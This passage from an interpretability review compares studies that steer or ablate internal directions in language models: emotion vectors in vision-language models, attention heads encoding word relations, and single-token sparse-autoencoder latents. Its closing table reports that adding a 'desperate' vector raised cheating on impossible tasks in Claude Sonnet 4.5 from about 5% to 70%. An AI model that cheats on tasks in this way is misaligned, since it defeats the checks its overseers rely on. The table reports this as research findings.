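Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, applied the same method to Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Ministral-3-8B, which read both text and images. For each of six emotions, they built some vectors from stories and others from images, including photographs of faces. Within a model, the text and image vectors for the same emotion had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31.

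They then added these vectors to the activations of a photograph's tokens while the model judged the emotion in a face. In Qwen3-VL, an image-based vector raised the log-probability of its own emotion by 4.96 on average and lowered that of the other five by 1.43. The decrease is less informative because probabilities add up to one, so raising one answer lowers the others even if the vector has no direct effect on them. Random vectors of the same length and vectors at right angles to the emotion vectors had almost no effect.

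The text-based vectors worked about as well as the image-based ones, despite the low cosines. This may be because each pair shares a small but important component. For example, two vectors with a cosine of 0.2 can share a component that makes up 20% of each one's squared length. If later layers respond only to that component, the two vectors will have the same effect.

This study also tested whether steering changed judgements other than emotion. In Qwen3-VL, steering changed the model's judgement of the emotion for 47% of the photographs in one collection, but its judgement of the person's gender for only 2%. Steering is therefore unlikely to have simply confused the model about the whole picture. It did affect related judgements, such as whether a scene was dangerous, which the "anger" and "fear" vectors made the model more likely to say.

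Xing and colleagues then removed the part of the activations that lay along any of the six emotion vectors. This harmed the model's ability to recognise emotions much more than removing a random part with the same number of dimensions. Removal gives better evidence than steering that the model ordinarily uses these directions, because it takes away information that was already there.

### Attention heads that represent a relation and heads that produce the answer

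In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that work separately. They found that the heads that represent a concept most clearly can differ from the heads that most affect the model's answers.

The study tested two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen 2.5 models on seven relations between words, such as antonyms. Each prompt contained examples of one relation followed by a new case to complete, as in "hot → cold, big → small, clean →". The prompts had three formats: English examples, examples in French or Spanish, and English multiple-choice questions. There were 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, or 1,050 in total.

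They scored every head in two ways:

- **Association.** They computed the cosine similarity between the head's outputs for every pair of prompts. The score was the rank correlation between these similarities and a list with 1 for each pair that shared a relation and 0 for the rest. A head scores highly if it gives similar outputs for antonym prompts in any format.
- **Effect.** They broke the pattern in a prompt by replacing the example words, as in "house → cold, eagle → small". They then inserted the head's average output from intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

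In all four models, none of the five heads with the highest association scores were among the five with the largest effects. The two top-twenty lists shared between zero and four heads. The two scores are still related further down the lists. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two top-100 lists shared 28 heads, while two random lists of 100 from the model's 1,024 heads would share about ten.

The choice of formats did not explain the difference. When Opiełka and colleagues inserted outputs from prompts in one format into prompts in another, they again found the heads from the effect list and not those from the association list.

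#### Steering with each set of heads

They then added up the outputs of the top heads on each list. The sum from the effect list is called a function vector. They call the other sum a concept vector, though the concept vectors in earlier sections were differences of means.

For the test, they used prompts that mixed antonym examples with English-to-French translations. After "salty →", Llama 3.1 70B normally started the French word for salty with a probability of 49%, and gave the antonym "sweet" only 2%. They added vectors built from antonym prompts in each format and recorded which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points:

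| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French examples | beginnings of two French words for "sweet", +31 and +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple-choice questions | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vectors encoded the format as well as the relation, so one of them produced the bracket that precedes a multiple-choice answer. Function vectors generally worked better when the formats matched, and concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects when the formats differed. Opiełka and colleagues chose the dose and number of heads that worked best for each model, so the reported effect sizes are biased upward.

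The concept vectors changed the answer even though the heads they came from had little effect when tested one at a time. Later layers can therefore respond to a vector that the model doesn't normally use to produce its answer. However, testing one head at a time can miss real contributions, because inserting only one head may have little effect on the answer if several supply the same information.

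### Latents for a single word

A latent that responds to only one word is the simplest case of an association, because anyone can check what it detects. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether ablating such a latent affects the model's use of that word. They compared sparse autoencoders from three sources on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters.

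The ablation tests used latents whose direction was much closer to one token's embedding (its starting vector) than to any other. The tests set each latent to zero and measured the change in that token's logit. They covered 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer. In 178 (86%), the drop in the logit was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Most of the individual effects were small. Latents for ordinary nouns made up 52% of those tested, and ablating one lowered the word's logit by 0.063 on average, which reduces the odds of the word by about 6%. Only 13% of these noun latents changed the logit by more than 0.1. The average drop was larger for function words, at 0.22, and for numbers and digits, at 0.52, which reduces the odds by about 41%. "Necessary" in the paper's title therefore means that ablating the latent tends to make the word less likely, not that the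 model cannot produce the word without it.

Part of the effect follows from how the researchers selected the latents. GPT-2 and Gemma use the same matrix to embed tokens and to turn the final activation into logits. A latent that points along a word's embedding therefore adds directly to that word's logit, and ablating the latent removes this contribution. This contribution should matter most in late layers, where Cho and colleagues found that ablation changed the output directly. In early layers, ablation disrupted the layers that followed, which is better evidence that later computation depends on the latent.

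#### The same test with different autoencoders

The result also depended on the SAE. Cho and colleagues compared latents for the same tokens on the same base model. Ablating a latent had lasting effects with Gemma Scope and BatchTopK SAEs, but the model mostly recovered with Llama Scope SAEs. In 96% to 98% of those cases, the token's rank among the possible next tokens returned to within a factor of two of its original rank, so a token that started second would end up no lower than fourth.

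Changing only the activation function, which determines when a latent is active, reversed this difference, so the activation function did not explain it. Cho and colleagues think other parts of the SAEs' training are the most likely cause, but they have not identified which.

If ablating an SAE latent doesn't change the model's output, that is only weak evidence that the concept has no effect, because other latents may carry the same information. Repeating the test with a second SAE, or removing a concept vector from the whole activation, would help show whether the concept really has no effect.

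### The studies compared

The studies differ in what they compared with the intervention, and this limits the claim that each result can support:

| Study | Association | Intervention | Control or comparison | Main result | Strongest supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of latents, Gemma 2 2B | Correlation above 0.9 between latents in neighbouring layers | Ablating one group and raising another | Single latents; accuracy on other tasks | 96% and 93% success on country facts, 48% and 23% on verbs | Hand-picked groups can redirect answers at a tuned dose |
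| Emotions and preferences, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Emotion scores correlate with Elo scores at up to 0.71 and −0.74 | Adding emotion vectors to half of the activities | Unsteered activities; vectors with opposite effects | Associations and effects correlate at 0.85 over 35 vectors | Adding these vectors shifts choices, largely in line with their pleasantness |
| Emotions and reward hacking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | "Desperate" score rises with failed attempts in one transcript | Adding or subtracting "desperate" and "calm" | Both signs and several doses | Cheating rises from about 5% to 70% with "desperate" | The "desperate" vector affects cheating in seven impossible tasks |
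| Emotions in three vision-language models | Text and image vectors for one emotion have cosines of 0.15 to 0.31 | Adding vectors to image tokens; removing all six directions | Random and perpendicular vectors; gender judgements | Text and image vectors have similar effects | The directions influence emotion judgements and contribute to ordinary recognition |
| Attention heads, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 | Similar outputs for one relation in any format | Inserting single heads' outputs; adding summed outputs | Insertion across formats; two kinds of vector | No overlap among the top five heads | The clearest representation of a relation need not have the largest effect on the answer |
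| Single-word latents, six models | Direction close to one token's embedding | Setting the latent to zero | Different SAEs on the same model | Lower logit in 178 of 208 conditions | Ablation usually makes the word less likely, but the effect depends on the SAE |
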